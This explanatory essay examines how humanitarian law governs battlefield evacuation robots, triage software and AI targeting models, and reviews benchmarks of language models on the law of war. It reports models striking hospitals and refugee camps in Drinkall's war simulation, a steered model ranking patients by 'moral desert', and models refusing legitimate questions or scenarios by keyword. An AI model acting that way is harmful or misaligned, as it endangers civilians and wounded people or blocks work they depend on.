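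The duty to collect wounded civilians is weaker than the duty to collect wounded soldiers. According to Gillard, the First Convention requires armies to collect wounded soldiers, but the Fourth only requires them to try to agree on evacuating wounded civilians from besieged or encircled areas. National manuals differ on the treatment of civilians. Under the British manual, the commander of a field hospital awaiting a battle may refer non-urgent civilian cases elsewhere even if the hospital has free beds. Under the Danish manual, there are no grounds for treating civilians and soldiers differently when they have acute needs after an engagement. Gillard reports general agreement that armed forces may not discriminate once wounded civilians are in their control.

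### Two places and four casualties

Suppose a robot with room for two stretchers reaches four wounded people: a lightly wounded soldier and a severely wounded soldier from its own side, a severely wounded enemy, and a civilian. Once it leaves, it will not return for several hours. The survival figures below are invented.

| Casualty | Survival if taken now | Survival if left for the next trip | Gain from going now |
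|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldier, lightly wounded | 99% | 99% | None |
| Own soldier, severely wounded | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Enemy soldier, severely wounded | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Civilian | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A programmer could tell the robot to rank them in at least four ways.

| Objective | Who gets the two places | Expected survivors out of four | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
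| Medical urgency (greatest danger of death if left) | Severely wounded own soldier and enemy soldier | 2.59 | Lawful |
| Lives saved (greatest gain from going now) | Enemy soldier and civilian | 2.74 | Lawful, though the word "urgent" leaves some room for argument |
| Return to duty | Both own soldiers, the lightly wounded one first | 1.99 | Forbidden |
| Side | Both own soldiers, the severely wounded one first | 1.99 | Forbidden |

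Prioritising by urgency and prioritising by lives saved give different rankings to the severely wounded soldier of the robot's own side, who is in the greatest danger but will probably die even if he is evacuated now. Both objectives use only medical facts, so the Protocol permits either. Care that will probably fail is not obviously more urgent than care that will probably work, though someone could argue that the Convention's word "urgent" favours the patient closest to death. The Danish manual endorses triage (sorting casualties for treatment) with the aim of helping as many people as possible as quickly as possible. The choice of objective matters most in a large war, where Butler (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, expects high casualties and limited resources to make such conflicts of values more prominent. In this example, the difference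 is 0.15 lives per trip, or 15 people over 100 similar trips, and the treaties leave the choice to the medical service.

Treating lightly wounded soldiers first so that they can return to duty serves a military purpose, even though it relies on a medical prognosis. This criterion also excludes enemies and civilians, because neither will return to that army's ranks. The case is harder if the lightly wounded soldier is the field hospital's only surgeon. Treating the surgeon first could save several other patients, which is a medical reason even though the need is not the surgeon's own. This is probably lawful if patients are waiting, but not if the army simply values surgeons.

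Ranking the wounded by side is the clearest breach. Gillard writes that a party may not put its own troops before the enemy's, or soldiers before civilians in a facility that treats both. Gillard quotes an account from Ethiopia in which soldiers ordered medical staff to take a bleeding patient out of the operating room to make way for a wounded militia member. A program that weights a party's own soldiers at 1.1 and everyone else at 1.0 applies the same preference less visibly and is just as unlawful.

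The Protocol protects all the wounded, "to whichever Party they belong", which leaves little room to argue that a place on a robot is transport rather than treatment, or that an enemy lying in the open is not yet in the army's power. A lawyer for a state outside the Protocol might still argue this under the 1949 text, but the argument is weak there too, because when a robot has no medic on board, the journey to a surgeon is the only treatment available.

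The absence of a medic affects the ranking of patients for evacuation. *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles* (Ramiccio, 2017) explains that American doctrine separates medical evacuation, in which attendants provide care on the way, from casualty evacuation, which uses whatever vehicle is available. Most robot trips resemble casualty evacuation. A patient who needs help breathing may be worse off alone on a robot for three hours than waiting one hour for a medic, so software should estimate the patient's chance of survival on the particular vehicle. Ramiccio describes a US Navy project for a unit under the stretcher that would supply ventilation, fluids and monitoring and keep a critically injured patient stable for at least two to six hours. Such a unit would change the ranking even if the injuries were the same.

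The treaties leave several other choices open, including how to weigh one patient's life against two patients' legs and how to break a tie, although they prohibit breaking it according to which side the patients are on. Age is partly a medical matter because it affects survival. But if a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old have the same chance of survival, preferring the younger merely because they have more years to live is much harder to defend on medical grounds.

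Security can affect who boards, but only by limiting what is possible. For example, a robot cannot search a man for grenades. If a wounded enemy soldier refuses to put down his rifle, the crew may leave him until someone can disarm him. Once he does put it down, his medical need decides his place in the evacuation order.

The crew also has duties to the two people who stay behind, since Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without medical assistance. Dressings, water and a radio take up little room on the robot, and the crew can report their exact position for the next trip. If the army has to abandon wounded people to the enemy, the same article requires it to leave some medical staff and supplies with them, as far as military considerations permit.

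### Whether cheap robots enlarge the duty

Rego observes that armies seem to accept leaving enemy wounded behind when a rescue would endanger their own people, and argues that robots have weakened this excuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Article 15 obliges an army to collect the enemy's wounded as well as its own.
2. In practice, armies have treated the duty as binding only when the risk to rescuers is acceptable. An officer may refuse to risk four medics for one wounded enemy, partly because losing the medics would deprive later casualties of care.
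3. A robot costing about $34,000 can replace the stretcher-bearers, so the rescue risks mostly equipment and a little operational security.
4. The excuse therefore fails in many cases where it used to succeed, and the duty reaches further than before.

Ramiccio had already argued in 2017 that robots could rescue casualties with less risk to rescuers, but wrote mainly about American troops. Rego extends this argument to the enemy's wounded, and its first step is plainly right.

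In the second step, Rego judges past practice too harshly by calling it a contradiction of the Conventions. "All possible measures" surely makes some allowance for danger, and few lawyers would require medics to walk into machine-gun fire. But this reading helps the argument, because if danger limits what is possible, removing the danger makes more measures possible, and therefore required, without any amendment to the treaty. The ruling on Eritrea supports the same conclusion, since an army with plenty of evacuation robots could not plead a lack of equipment. Danger must also be the army's real reason for not collecting the wounded, which it is not if the army sends four medics under fire for one of its own soldiers but never for an enemy in the same position.

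The third step is the weakest, partly because somebody has to put the casualty on the robot. Antonina Horuzha climbed on by herself near Lyman, and Kostiantyn Vlasenko fastened his own harness before a drone lifted him out. An enemy soldier lying alone in no man's land with a shattered pelvis can do neither, so an army would still have to send people or build a machine that can lift him safely. Robots remove most of the risk only when the casualty can move or has comrades beside him.

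Rego concedes in the notes that the limited range of drones leaves their operators vulnerable. A rescue that keeps a crew at a forward position for another six hours adds to that risk, but the risk is still usually smaller than that of carrying a stretcher across open ground. The objection therefore weakens the third step without defeating it.

A rescue can also cost far more than the price of one robot. Ukrainian forces lost six robots before a seventh brought out the soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. At Rego's price, the six cost about $204,000. Rego believes the drafters expected rescue to be expensive and did not treat expense as an excuse. But Rego admits that resources are finite and wants governments to budget for the duty in advance.

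Scarcity is a more serious problem than price because a robot that is fetching a wounded enemy cannot do another job at the same time. If the other job is fetching a casualty from its own side, the ban on adverse distinction requires the crew to choose on medical grounds. If it is an ammunition run, the treaties give much less guidance. Article 15 can hardly require an army to stop supplying its guns until it has collected every wounded enemy, since it would then have to stop fighting. But an army with hundreds of robots cannot plausibly keep all of them on ammunition runs and say that rescue was impossible. Between these extremes, the law does not set the share of robots that an army must use for rescue.

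The security risk depends on where the robot goes. A robot on a road that the enemy already watches reveals little, but one that drives back to a hidden dugout may lead Russian drones to everyone inside. The crew can reduce this risk by having the robot take the casualty to a separate handover point. If someone fakes a wound or booby-traps a body, the army loses only a machine, as with a false surrender.

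Rego's conclusion therefore holds for a narrower set of cases than the essay suggests. If an available robot is within reach of a wounded enemy who can climb aboard, the route does not expose a hidden position, and no casualty in greater need is waiting, an army would find it very hard to justify leaving him. Such cases may become more common as drones do more of the fighting. The ICRC's *Updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention on Wounded and Sick* asks how anyone can collect the wounded when there are no troops on the ground. A drone crew that wounds a man from 20 kilometres away has no stretcher-bearers near him, but its brigade may have a robot that can reach him.

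Rego does not discuss a simpler option. Article 15 calls for a truce or local arrangement, whenever circumstances permit, to remove and exchange the wounded. Two commanders could agree not to fire for two hours on unarmed robots collecting casualties, so that each side could retrieve its own. This requires some trust, but no medic would be exposed to fire if the other side broke the agreement.

### A hundred casualties in an hour

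How far robots expand what is possible depends partly on how many an army needs. In *Casualty Evacuation Process Comparison of Single Patient Evacuation With Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Laine, Okkonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how many robots it would take to move 100 casualties from the front to a battalion aid station within 60 minutes.

The realistic distances came from an exercise in Finland in May and June 2024 with 431 conscripts, 27 officers and 37 reserve officer students. Each group completed four scenarios. In half of the simulations, an operator openly steered the evacuation robot. In the others, the researchers presented it as fully autonomous while people secretly controlled it (the "Wizard of Oz" method). The fleet sizes were calculated rather than measured in trials with robots moving patients.

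Each robot in the calculation carries one casualty and needs two minutes to load. It starts at the front, so its first trip is one-way and every later trip is a round trip. For a distance of D kilometres and a speed of V kilometres per hour, the time in minutes for n evacuations is:

(2 + 60D/V) + (n − 1) × (2 + 120D/V)

A robot covering 5 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour takes 12 minutes for the first evacuation and 22 for each later one. It can make three trips in 56 minutes, so evacuating 100 casualties in that time requires 34 robots. The comparison vehicle is an American armoured ambulance that carries five people, takes ten minutes to load and costs $1.8 million. The assumed price of $60,000 per robot is arbitrary.

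| Distance | Robot speed | Robots needed | Cost of robots | Ambulances needed at 30 km/h | Cost of ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 km/h | 50 | $3 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 1 km | 15 km/h | 17 | $1.02 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 1 km | 30 km/h | 10 | $0.6 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 5 km | 30 km/h | 34 | $2.04 million | 10 | $18 million |
| 10 km | 30 km/h | 100 | $6 million | 20 | $36 million |

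The robots are cheaper in every row. The paper misprints the cost per casualty at ten times the correct figure, since $3 million for 100 people is $30,000 each, not $300,000. The error affects both vehicles, so it doesn't change the comparison.

The assumptions favour the robots. If they had to start at the aid station, each could make only two trips at 5 kilometres, and the army would need 50 robots instead of 34. The calculation also assumes that the enemy destroys no robots. Near Kupiansk, where a robot survives three or four missions, perhaps a quarter to a third of the trips would fail, some with a casualty on board. Laine and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare survival rates and say that later studies should include the destruction of vehicles.

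Distance is an even bigger problem in Ukraine. The robot Vivdych describes near Dobropillia carried its casualty 14 kilometres. At 5 kilometres per hour, that trip takes almost three hours, so adding robots would not meet the 60-minute target.

The one-hour target is not a legal requirement, since "without delay" does not mean within an hour, and the number of robots needed depends heavily on the deadline. Laine and colleagues cite a British consensus study that found a tipping point at about eight hours, when temporary measures such as shunts in damaged blood vessels often begin to fail. At 10 kilometres and 30 kilometres per hour, the same formula gives 100 robots for a one-hour deadline and 10 for an eight-hour deadline. Some patients who would have lived with the larger fleet would die waiting for the smaller one.

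The duty in Article 15 depends on the means available, so it does not oblige an army to buy 100 robots. But a commander who has ten and expects heavy casualties 10 kilometres away can calculate beforehand that they will bring in only ten people in the first hour. Taking "all possible measures" therefore includes arranging other transport and keeping some cargo robots in reserve. Laine and colleagues favour a mix of vehicles. Small robots can start collecting people during the fighting, when a large ambulance would be an easy target, and can bring out the severely injured first. This weakens another common excuse, that evacuation had to wait until the shooting stopped.

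### Software that chooses who goes first

If a robot arrives without a medic, somebody must still assess injuries and decide which patients come first. Researchers have worked on software for both tasks, much of it with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system for judging injuries that its developers tested in the field during the DARPA Triage Challenge. The system uses a Bayesian network to combine uncertain clues into probabilities. For example, a casualty who lies still may be asleep, but one who lies still in a pool of blood is more likely to be dying. The developers want the system to support expert responders rather than replace their judgment, and they plan safeguards to keep a human involved.

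DARPA's In the Moment programme funds work on software that chooses between patients as a particular kind of person would, an approach called decision-maker alignment. The idea starts from the fact that competent people disagree about triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios for testing this alignment. Each scenario has some background, a question and several possible decisions. The researchers labelled the decisions as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, drawing the attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. A language model passes if it picks the decision that fits the requested attribute level.

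Later work used the same scenarios. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests 12 targets, a high and a low level for each of six attributes. *ALIGN* (2025) steers a language model towards a target through written instructions, and one of its examples shows the legal problem. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because of the injuries. With a high target for "moral desert", it treated the other person first, for having more "moral merit".

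Steering worked as intended, but the experiment measured only whether software can follow a chosen value, and did not address whether an army may lawfully choose it. In a war, the second decision would break Article 12. An enemy soldier in the thief's place would still have priority if his injuries were more urgent, even if he had just shot at an ambulance.

The six attributes fare very differently under the treaties.

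| Attribute | What a high setting favours | Compatibility with the treaty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Following the standard procedure | Lawful if the procedure ranks people only on medical grounds |
| Fairness | Treating similar cases alike | Required between sides; a low setting is unlawful if it admits non-medical grounds |
| Risk aversion | A safer option over a gamble | The treaties are silent |
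| Continuing care | Patients already receiving care | Lawful if interruption would harm them, but not as a reason to keep a scratched hand ahead of a severed artery |
| Moral desert | People who seem to deserve help more | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | The greatest total benefit | Lawful if benefit means survival or health; forbidden if it means military value |

The low fairness setting in *DecisionFlow* needs particular caution because a model could easily interpret its instructions as permission to prefer officers or its own side. The instructions refer to prioritisation criteria that reflect the "unique demands" of a military environment.

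### Copying a human decision-maker

Matching software to a chosen person has advantages where the law leaves a choice. An army already decides which doctor runs an aid station, and two good doctors may order the same patients differently. Software that copies one of them uses the same discretion. Explicit settings also expose preferences that a tired officer might never admit to. If the enemy's wounded keep coming last, an inspector can trace the pattern to a setting such as "moral desert: high" in a configuration file.

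Scoring a program on how closely it matches a surgeon's decisions can reward breaking the law. If the surgeon always puts soldiers of their own side first, a program that copies the surgeon perfectly will get a perfect score for alignment and break the law whenever that preference decides the order of treatment. *ALIGN* shows that an unsteered model can comply with the law better than a steered one.

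*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), also from In the Moment, applies the approach outside field medicine. People choosing their own insurance can reasonably want software that matches their attitude to risk, because they will live with the result. A wounded enemy has no say in whose values the robot copies, and Article 12 forbids applying some of those values to his treatment.

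An army could make copying compatible with the treaty by letting the program choose only among lawful options. It would need to hide each casualty's side and past conduct from the part of the program that ranks patients, and offer no setting for moral desert. Even with sides hidden, the program might put the army's own soldiers first. The army may have blood groups and medical histories for them but not for enemy soldiers, and a risk-averse program might rank patients with fuller records higher. Developers would therefore have to check the program's rankings as well as the information it receives.

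In the four-casualty example, the enemy soldier gets a place whether the robot ranks by urgency or by lives saved. The program could therefore copy a trusted medic only in deciding whether the second place goes to the severely wounded soldier from its own side or to the civilian.

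## Putting legal rules into a machine: written tests and trained models

A triage program can keep to lawful options only if engineers give it a way to identify them. They can write the legal rules as explicit tests and have the program check each option against them, or they can take a model trained on huge amounts of text, including legal text, and ask it what the law allows in a particular situation. Most work on either approach concerns attacks, so anyone building a supply or evacuation robot has to decide how much of it applies.

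### Arkin's governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early proposal for written tests in 2009. He wanted armed robots to have an "ethical governor", a name that recalls the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The robot's other software would propose an action, and the governor would check it against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor would let the robot fire only if no constraint forbade the shot and at least one required it.

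Blocking is a safe default for a weapon, because a weapon that does nothing breaks no rule on attacks. The same default is unsafe for an evacuation robot, which may be about to drive away from a wounded man whom the law requires somebody to collect.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, observe that a 2012 version of Arkin's robot concentrates more on morality than on law, and that its written rules are not connected to software that learns from data. They try to fill both gaps with their own model.

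### A model of a lawful attack

The model describes a hypothetical targeting system that follows NATO's procedure for planning strikes. A commander could delegate all of the legal tests to it, or only one, and would remain legally responsible either way. It has seven steps:

1. The system lists the available options. Each combines a target with a weapon, its ammunition and a means of delivery.
2. A filter removes options aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
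3. The system predicts the possible results of each remaining option and their probabilities.
4. It gives each result one score for military advantage and another for civilian wellbeing, which covers life, health, property and infrastructure. More harm means a lower wellbeing score.
5. It combines the scores of an option's possible results into an expected score.
6. It applies the legal tests.
7. It ranks the options that pass by military advantage.

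The first five steps may rely on machine learning that nobody can fully explain. Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit, so an investigator can later see why an option passed.

The formula for the fifth step is:

expected score = Σ P(r | s, d) × v(r)

Here s is the situation, d is the decision, r is a possible result, P(r | s, d) is the probability of that result given the situation and the decision, and v(r) is its score. Σ means that the system adds up the products of probability and score for all results above a minimum probability. Suppose a strike has an 80 percent chance of hitting a depot, which scores 10 for military advantage, and a 20 percent chance of missing, which scores 0. The expected military advantage is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

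Three of the legal tests compare the expected scores for military advantage (MA) and civilian wellbeing (Civ). In simplified notation, x is the option under test, y is any other available option, and p is the coefficient that sets the limit for proportionality.

| Test | Option x passes if |
|---|---|
| Choice of target | No y has MA(y) = MA(x) and Civ(y) > Civ(x) |
| Proportionality | MA(x) ≤ p × Civ(x) |
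| Minimisation of harm | MA(x) × Civ(x) ≥ MA(y) × Civ(y) for every y |

An option must pass all five tests. The first comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker who could gain a similar military advantage from several targets to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The second represents the ban on excessive incidental harm, and the third represents the duty to keep that harm as low as feasible. The last two rule out options that fall short of the commander's goals or use a forbidden weapon.

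### Checking the formulas

Suppose an army wants to strike an ammunition depot and has three options. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10, and p is 1.

| Option | MA | Civ | Proportionality: MA ≤ Civ | MA × Civ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb tonight | 6 | 8 | Passes | 48 |
| Large bomb tonight | 9 | 6 | Fails | 54 |
| Small bomb tomorrow night, when the depot is fuller | 9 | 8 | Fails | 72 |

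As printed, the proportionality formula is backwards, because at equal civilian wellbeing, more military advantage can only turn a pass into a fail. Tomorrow's small bomb fails the test and tonight's passes, even though both leave civilians equally well off and tomorrow's gains more and so should be easier to justify. A strike that gained nothing would always pass, although the commander's goals would normally rule it out.

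The minimisation test has a different fault. If the army cannot wait until tomorrow, only the large bomb and the small bomb remain as options. The large bomb has the higher product, so it passes and the small bomb fails, even though the test is meant to minimise harm. The large bomb then fails proportionality, so neither strike passes both tests, although the small bomb may well be lawful.

The minimisation formula also compares each option with all the others, including those that another test will reject. If tomorrow's strike required a banned munition, its score of 72 would eliminate the other two options before the weapons test removed it. The article's cross-references are also wrong. Its description of the proportionality module cites the formula for forbidden weapons, so a programmer who followed the numbering would build the wrong test.

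### The two earlier papers

The same researchers had published two papers on the model in 2022. The first, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, used incidental harm (IH) in the tests instead of civilian wellbeing. An option was proportionate if its ratio of incidental harm to military advantage (MA) satisfied IH / MA ≤ p, and the minimisation test selected the option with the lowest ratio.

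That proportionality test correctly makes a strike easier to justify as its military advantage increases. If the three strikes are expected to cause 3, 4 and 3 civilian casualties, their ratios are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.33, so all three pass when p is 0.5.

The error probably arose when the researchers replaced harm with wellbeing. The 2023 article describes wellbeing as inversely proportional to harm, so Civ = k / IH, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the earlier test gives MA × Civ ≥ k / p. In the example, k is 24 and the minimum, k / p, is 48, and all three strikes pass again. The correct test therefore sets a minimum for the product of the two scores instead of comparing them with each other, as the printed test does.

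The fault in the minimisation test is older and looks deliberate. The ratio for the large bomb (0.44) is lower than for tonight's small bomb (0.50), so the 2022 formula also selects the large bomb and accepts a fourth casualty. Kwik and colleagues explain that commanders need not take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is correct, but it only permits a commander to choose the large bomb, whereas the formula requires it. No rule of IHL obliges an army to harm an extra civilian for a better result.

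A better test would use the commander's goals, which the model already contains. The system would first discard every lawful option that achieves too little, then choose the one with the highest civilian score from the rest. If the commander needs an advantage of at least 6, the system would rank tonight's small bomb above the large one. If the commander needs at least 9 and the strike cannot wait, only the large bomb remains, and the army may use it only if it passes the proportionality test.

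The two versions of the target test also differ. The 2022 formula applies when two targets offer approximately equal advantage, which is close to the treaty's word "similar", but it does not define how close they must be. The 2023 formula requires exact equality, which is rare in calculated scores. It would not apply to targets scored 8.00 and 8.01. The 2022 formula also mistakenly selects the second target whenever its condition is not met. If a bridge offers an advantage of 9 and a shed offers 1, it selects whichever the programmer listed second.

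The second paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents a formal model with an experimental verification. The 2023 article cites this work for trials of some of the tests, but still contains the reversed inequality.

Written tests can still be useful. The article states the proportionality rule correctly in prose and gets it wrong only in the symbols, where a lawyer is unlikely to look. But because the rule is written down, anyone can expose the mistake with three invented strikes and a little multiplication. A neural network that had learned the same mistake would have no written rule to inspect. Formalising a law makes errors easier to find, provided someone who understands both the law and the notation looks for them, and few people understand both. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation given in Brussels, observes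 that many of those who develop and buy military AI lack legal expertise, and lists features and specifications that break the law among the likely results.

### Where the scores come from

Even with correct formulas, the system needs scores, and Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that assigning them is the hardest part. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is much less clear whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with people in it.

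They suggest that engineers could write a formula to calculate a score from the type of weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings nearby. Alternatively, people could label many possible results with numbers, and a program could learn to predict the labels. They argue that human judgment still influences the machine indirectly either way, but they leave open whether that amounts to human control.

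Labellers would disagree with one another, as the academics and officers in *Unreliable protection* did. If half the labellers rate a strike 2 and the other half rate it 8, a program trained to predict the average will learn 5, which none of them chose. The law allows two reasonable commanders to reach different decisions, but a single value of p cannot represent both.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive the weights of ethical attributes automatically, but in its example of an autonomous weapon it assumes a system that can already "provide reliable scores" for proportionality.

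### The model for a supply robot

A supply robot attacks nobody, so most of the model's legal tests lose their legal basis. Some are still useful in a different form.

| Part of the model | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for unlawful targets | Falls away, though the robot must still detect people |
| Choice of target | Falls away as law; constant care supports a similar test for routes |
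| Proportionality | Falls away as law; useful at most for cancelling trips |
| Minimisation of harm | Survives through constant care, but without the product of scores |
| Commander's goals | Survive as a deadline and a lowest acceptable chance of arrival |
| Forbidden weapons | Becomes a check for forbidden markings, emblems and loads |
| Ranking by military advantage | Becomes a ranking by danger to civilians |

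The cut-off for unlikely results would also have to be removed. Zurek and colleagues leave out results that have no reasonable chance of happening. This may matter little in a bombing raid, where some harm is often likely, but the harm a supply robot does consists almost entirely of rare events. A 1 percent cut-off would exclude a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, so the road through the village would appear perfectly safe.

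The missing duties matter more than the ones that no longer apply. The model selects from a list of attacks, and if none passes, the system reports that no lawful attack can achieve the goals. That is acceptable for a weapon, but a supply robot that comes across a casualty or a surrendering soldier needs a rule that requires it to act. Engineers could fit such a rule into the same framework by having the program add "stop and call the operator" to its options, and delete "drive on", whenever the camera detects someone who may need help.

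The detector that the rule depends on would be hard to build, even though the rule itself would be easy to write. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 objects that a fleet of robots passes is a wounded person, and that a detector finds 95 percent of the wounded but raises a false alarm for 2 percent of everything else. Over 10,000 objects, it will find 9 or 10 wounded people and raise about 200 false alarms. Operators who get about 21 false alarms for every correct report may stop looking carefully. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the wounded. The "should be recognized" standard in Article 41 does not specify a detection rate.

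Two other duties depend on information that the scores do not contain. To avoid using civilians as a shield, the program needs data on why the enemy rarely attacks a route, as well as how often it attacks. To comply with the medical rules, the program needs a record of who assigned the robot and what it has carried since then. The model processes one moment at a time, so engineers would have to add that record.

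### What language models know and what they do

Large language models could avoid much of this work. They can read an order in ordinary language and recognise that "clinic" and "aid post" may refer to the same protected place. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) identifies such differences in meaning as one of the obstacles to machines following the law. Whether the models then act lawfully depends heavily on how researchers test them.

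Models do best when the illegality is obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests, each designed to draw out a violation of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and some, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused over 98 percent.

GPT-4o also answers questions about the rules accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. AI models drafted the questions and people checked them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for first with an average of 95.4 percent, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 percent. Guessing would give about 33 percent, since each question has three answers to choose from.

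The same model did much worse when it had to act. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated an air conflict among six fictional countries, with one language model controlling all six. In each of 14 turns, the model chose three actions for every country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, split equally among settings in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

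| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A model that refused nearly every openly unlawful request and picked the right rule 19 times out of 20 still struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars. The average estimated casualties per strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

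The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and the casualty estimates are rough averages from a few past attacks. The study did not compare the models with human players. Six countries choosing three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per run, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. The categories also do not match the law exactly. IHL has no separate class of dual-use objects, and a commercial airport, which Drinkall counts as civilian, can become a military objective if an air force uses it. These limitations do not easily explain a strike on a refugee camp, however, and a model that suggests one every few simulated wars is not fit to advise on targets.

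### Newer models and smaller ones

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model for a course of action. Many scenarios contained a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected site. The compliance score is the share of these problems that a model handled lawfully.

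| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 to 92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6 to 82.2% |
| Three small models running on a laptop | 31.0 to 38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed | 7.5 to 14.5% |

The lowest scores matter most for robots, because a robot that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre and has to rely on one that runs on its own computer. The compressed versions store each of the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but sharply reduced their compliance. They were also slow, averaging 17 to 20 seconds per decision.

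Small models do much better on multiple-choice questions than on scenarios. LLaMA 3 8B answered 88.7 percent of the questions correctly in Johns and colleagues' test, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B handled only 31 percent of the legal problems in *WARBENCH*. Size may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question often names the rule it is testing, whereas in a scenario the model must recognize that a rule applies. Li and colleagues found that models that did not mention a legal constraint also tended to break it. The five models with a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering, gained an average of 3.8 percentage points when they used it.

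Small differences between the best models should not count for much. The three language models that graded the answers were also among the nine tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, AI judges using a checklist written by military lawyers agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average. The 3.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro is much smaller than the judges' average disagreement rate of 11.1 percent.

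The same check offers some support for combining written tests with trained models. Without the checklist, agreement with the experts fell to 71.1 percent, and the model judges wrongly condemned 20 percent of the lawful decisions instead of 6.2 percent. But the check used 27 scenarios, so the improvement in agreement amounts to only about five cases per judge.

### Tests for support work

*WARBENCH* and Drinkall's simulation both test decisions about fighting. Johns and colleagues cover more topics, with questions on neutrality, accurate reporting and the treatment of detainees. Even the stronger models did less well on some topics, including detainees. Not all of the questions concern the law of war; one is about whether an ethics official must respond promptly to a query about an admiral's or general's financial disclosure.

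Some models in that test refused questions containing words such as "engage" or "hostile intent". In *WARBENCH*, the three closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Refusing to plan a strike may be prudent, but refusals have different consequences in support work. If a dispatch program refused an evacuation request because the message mentioned hostile fire, nobody would send the robot.

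Physical skill is another weak point. *ARC* (2026) summarises ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test of whether models understand a particular robot's physical safety limits, such as how much force it may use. When models had to consider those limits together with physics and camera images, even GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 violated the constraints at least 30 percent of the time. Those models date from 2025, and the test did not cover armed conflict. But a robot that lifts an injured soldier with too much force has failed to care for him, even if its software can state the rules of the Geneva Conventions correctly.

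An army could test whether a program meets some legal duties in support work without anyone judging the legality of each answer. It could give a triage dispatch program a thousand pairs of casualties with identical injuries but different nationalities, then swap the nationalities within each pair. If the swap consistently changes who goes first, the program is distinguishing by nationality, which the First Geneva Convention forbids. Testers would have to repeat each pair several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. A similar test could swap ranks, or label the same casualty a soldier and then a civilian.

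### DARPA's readiness scores

DARPA, which funded much of the triage research, has a programme called ASIMOV that is unrelated to Google's test of the same name. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, later said it was working with two of the teams, one led by the software company Kitware.

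*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which staff from both companies helped write, describes a readiness test that closely matches the programme's aim. The team tried it on a simulated drone that searches an area and reports what it finds, such as a mobile radar. The drone fires nothing, so this test is closer to support work than the other military tests are, although the drone's reports could help someone plan a strike.

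*REBAR* starts from the principles that an AI system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues break these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observable results that a computer can check. One result is whether the drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle appears. Each result has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. For detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest of these conditions sets the score. Finding a vehicle through thick fog at noon therefore counts as an easy task, because the light is good.

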